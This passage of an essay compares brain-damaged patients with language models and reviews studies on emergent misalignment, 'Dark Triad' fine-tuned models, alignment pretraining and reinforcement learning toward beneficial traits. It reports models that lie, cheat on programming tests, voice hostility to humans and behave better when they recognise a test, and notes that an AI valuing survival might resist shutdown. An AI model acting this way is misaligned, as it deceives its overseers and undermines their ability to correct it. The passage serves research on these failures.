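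Giving a machine a stake in its own survival could also create new problems. Bostrom points out that an agent with almost any long-term goal has some reason to keep itself running, because it can then keep pursuing that goal. A machine that also valued its "health" as an end in itself might resist being switched off even more strongly.

### Training a model to behave badly

Experiments on language models can test whether good behaviour and ability can vary independently. In pretraining, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, its developers train it to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Anyone with access can then fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a small set of examples.

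In 2025 Jan Betley and others reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure computer code began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Other kinds of bad examples have similar effects. Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student at USC, told Crable about a model that learned the wrong trivia answer that Paris is the capital of Germany, and then made racist remarks and talked about killing humans.

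Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) produced the effect in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* by fine-tuning a model to give inaccurate or unsafe answers to health questions. On scales from 0 to 1, the model's score fell by 0.35 on a test of medical conversations, as one would expect, but also by 0.46 on general questions about alignment and by 0.27 on a test of whether it follows OpenAI's rules for its behaviour.

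These results show that bad behaviour can spread from one subject to others, but they are weak evidence that ability survives. The medical score could have been lower because the model had lost medical knowledge or because it no longer used the knowledge it still had. To show a dissociation like EVR's, researchers need scores in unrelated subjects, such as mathematics, from before and after the fine-tuning.

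*“Dark Triad” Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the clinical cases because it uses psychologists' own questionnaires. The researchers fine-tuned seven language models to answer as someone with extreme psychopathy, narcissism or Machiavellianism (a manipulative, strategic disposition) would. The training set for Machiavellianism had only 36 agree-or-disagree statements, the one for psychopathy had at most 64, and a combined "dark" set had about 140. The researchers then gave the models different questionnaires, moral dilemmas and opportunities to lie.

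Models trained on the psychopathy questionnaire scored higher on a separate five-point measure of psychopathy, rising from 2.16 to 3.58. They lied an average of 1.53 times in three chances to gain by deceiving someone, up from 1.03. Their scores fell from 4.64 to 2.89 on a scale where lower scores mean more pleasure in other people's suffering. But they described themselves as no worse at understanding others' feelings (3.84, compared with 3.62). This pattern resembles the usual account of psychopathy.

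It is weak evidence about ability, though, because the models rated themselves, and self-ratings were a poor guide to ability among Utanğaç and Lander's human participants. A model trained to fill in one questionnaire like a callous person may also have learned to fill in others that way. The training was not very specific either, since every dark version scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait it had learned.

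The moral dilemmas are more informative. In half of them, harming someone would bring a large enough benefit to justify the harm on utilitarian grounds, and in the other half it would not. A method from Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski uses the difference to estimate two things, much as the CNI model does. Sensitivity to consequences (U) is how much more often someone rejects unjustified harm than harm with a large benefit. Aversion to harm (D) is how often they reject harm when they are not deciding by its consequences:

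U = rejection of unjustified harm − rejection of beneficial harm

D = rejection of beneficial harm / (1 − U)

Applying these formulas to the average results gives:

| Model | Accepts unjustified harm | Accepts beneficial harm | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 22.3% | 49.6% | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Combined "dark" training | 44.3% | 71.9% | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Psychopathy training | 50.2% | 70.6% | 0.20 | 0.37 |

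Combined training greatly reduced the models' aversion to harm but barely changed their sensitivity to consequences, so they could evidently still tell a useful sacrifice from a pointless one. Psychopathy training reduced both aversion and sensitivity, roughly the pattern Gawronski's group found in people with more psychopathic traits. These estimates are rough because they combine seven different models. Choosing an answer to a dilemma is also a narrow test of reasoning.

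Fine-tuning on a few dozen statements can hardly teach a model what callous people are like, so the model must already have been able to imitate them. The fine-tuning made it more likely to do so.

### Training a model to behave well

If values and abilities can separate, researchers should also be able to improve a model's behaviour without changing its capabilities much. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried this during pretraining in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained several small models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and varied what the text said about AI. For one model, they added millions of invented documents, including news articles and science fiction, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and behaves well. These made up about 1% of its training text. Another model got documents about AIs behaving badly, and for a third they removed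 most discussion of AI.

They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with one good and one bad option. In one, an AI must decide whether its successor will share the developers' goals or secretly share the AI's own. The researchers based most of the scenarios on articles and similar material, and the added documents covered the same situations. To test whether the lessons carried over to other situations, they based another 1,503 scenarios on textbook chapters that they had not used for the documents. The last column shows average scores on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills after post-training.

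| Training text | Bad choices, familiar scenarios | Bad choices, new scenarios | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 49% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 48% |
| Documents about good AIs added | 9% | 6% | 45% |
| Documents about bad AIs added | 51% | 40% | – |

The model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs made four-fifths fewer bad choices in the familiar scenarios, while its average ability score fell by less than a tenth. But its score on a test of common sense about physical objects fell from 66% to 55%. Pretraining is expensive, so Tice and colleagues could not repeat it to check how much of this was chance. When they added the documents only near the end of pretraining, the average ability score fell by about two points instead of four.

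The improvement in behaviour also persisted after post-training. When the researchers told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about good AIs chose the bad option 9% of the time, while the ordinary model chose it 34% of the time. But it was no better protected against emergent misalignment than the ordinary model.

Choosing the better of two written options is closer to moral judgement than to moral conduct. EVR could have passed such a test. These models were too weak to carry out complicated tasks on their own, so the experiment cannot show how they would have acted.

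Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a more capable model by reinforcement learning, replacing 5% of its usual training data with conversations in which it earned rewards for fifteen beneficial traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A comparison model had the same amount of training but only the usual data. The first model did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 tests of safe and beneficial behaviour and significantly worse on three. Its average score across all 53 tests was 9.1 percentage points higher.

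The benefits spread beyond the subjects in the training data. In another experiment, all the added conversations were about health, and the resulting model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, on programming tasks that could not be solved honestly, it avoided cheating 40% of the time, compared with 14% for the comparison model. The benefits depended on the choice of reward. A model trained on the same varied conversations as the first model, but rewarded for general helpfulness, showed no significant improvement on ten representative tests.

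The model trained on beneficial traits did not become less capable, and it did better on some tests. It correctly answered 76.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions, against 71.5% for the comparison model, and completed 30.5% of a set of programming tasks, against 23.4%. Its lead in competition mathematics could be due to chance.

Good behaviour therefore came with no measurable loss of ability, but the results do not show that the two are independent. A model that learns to check its claims and admit uncertainty may become both more honest and better at science. Some of the tests of beneficial behaviour also measure knowledge, since a model cannot give safe medical advice without knowing some medicine.

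The model refused more often than the other model, in 2.7% of everyday conversations compared with 1.5%, but refusals alone don't explain its better results. On questions that both models answered, it still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

Understanding the reasons for good behaviour may help it carry over to new situations. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe *Teaching Claude Why*, an Anthropic study that Kutasov and colleagues published in May 2026. Training models on documents that explained why an AI should behave in certain ways improved their behaviour in new situations more than training them only on examples of good behaviour. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour in one set of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on cases very similar to a test improved the score on that test but not on separate checks. The patients with early frontal damage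 similarly knew simple moral rules but had difficulty applying them.

These experiments support Millidge's view more than Soares's, because good behaviour learned in one setting carried over to many others, though emergent misalignment shows that bad behaviour can too. But Soares's prediction is about systems that can master whole fields of science far beyond their training, and he wrote in 2022 that good results from weaker models would not change his mind. He admits that this is inconvenient, since sceptics may not see convincing evidence until it is too late.

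### Where the comparison with brain damage fails

A fine-tuned model and a patient with a brain injury can both behave normally at first and badly afterwards while keeping many of their abilities. But fine-tuning adjusts the numbers inside a model without necessarily destroying anything, whereas a brain injury destroys tissue. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which training on bad advice suppressed patterns of internal activity linked to helpful, assistant-like behaviour. Researchers made the model behave well again by reactivating those patterns, but nobody could restore EVR's behaviour this way.

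Researchers can also adjust a trait by degrees. Qureshi summarises work comparing a model's internal activity with and without a trait such as maliciousness. Researchers can use the difference to strengthen or weaken the trait, though it does not reveal everything the model has learned about evil. This is more like changing how much weight a person gives to others than removing part of the brain. It also violates Davies's assumption that damage only removes components.

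A second difference is that fine-tuning teaches by example, as bad company can, whereas a tumour teaches its victim nothing. A model that learns to give dangerous medical advice sees hundreds or thousands of examples of someone doing so. Several of the researchers whom Jagadeesh and colleagues cite think the model then adopts the kind of character who would give such advice, which would explain why it misbehaves elsewhere.

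Frontal damage seems to do more harm in infancy than in adulthood, but timing made little difference when Tice and colleagues added documents about good AIs to pretraining. A model that read them only in the last 1% of pretraining made the bad choice 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had read such documents throughout. These models, at least, did not have to learn good behaviour early in pretraining.

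In one respect, models make better subjects than patients, because researchers can copy a model, train the copies differently and give them all the same tests. Nobody tested EVR's intelligence before he fell ill. But a model, like EVR, may behave well in a test and not outside it, and it may behave better because it recognises the test. To reduce this risk, Jagadeesh and colleagues based 16 of their 53 tests on real conversations with users. The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 14 of them, but its average lead was only 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 across all the tests.
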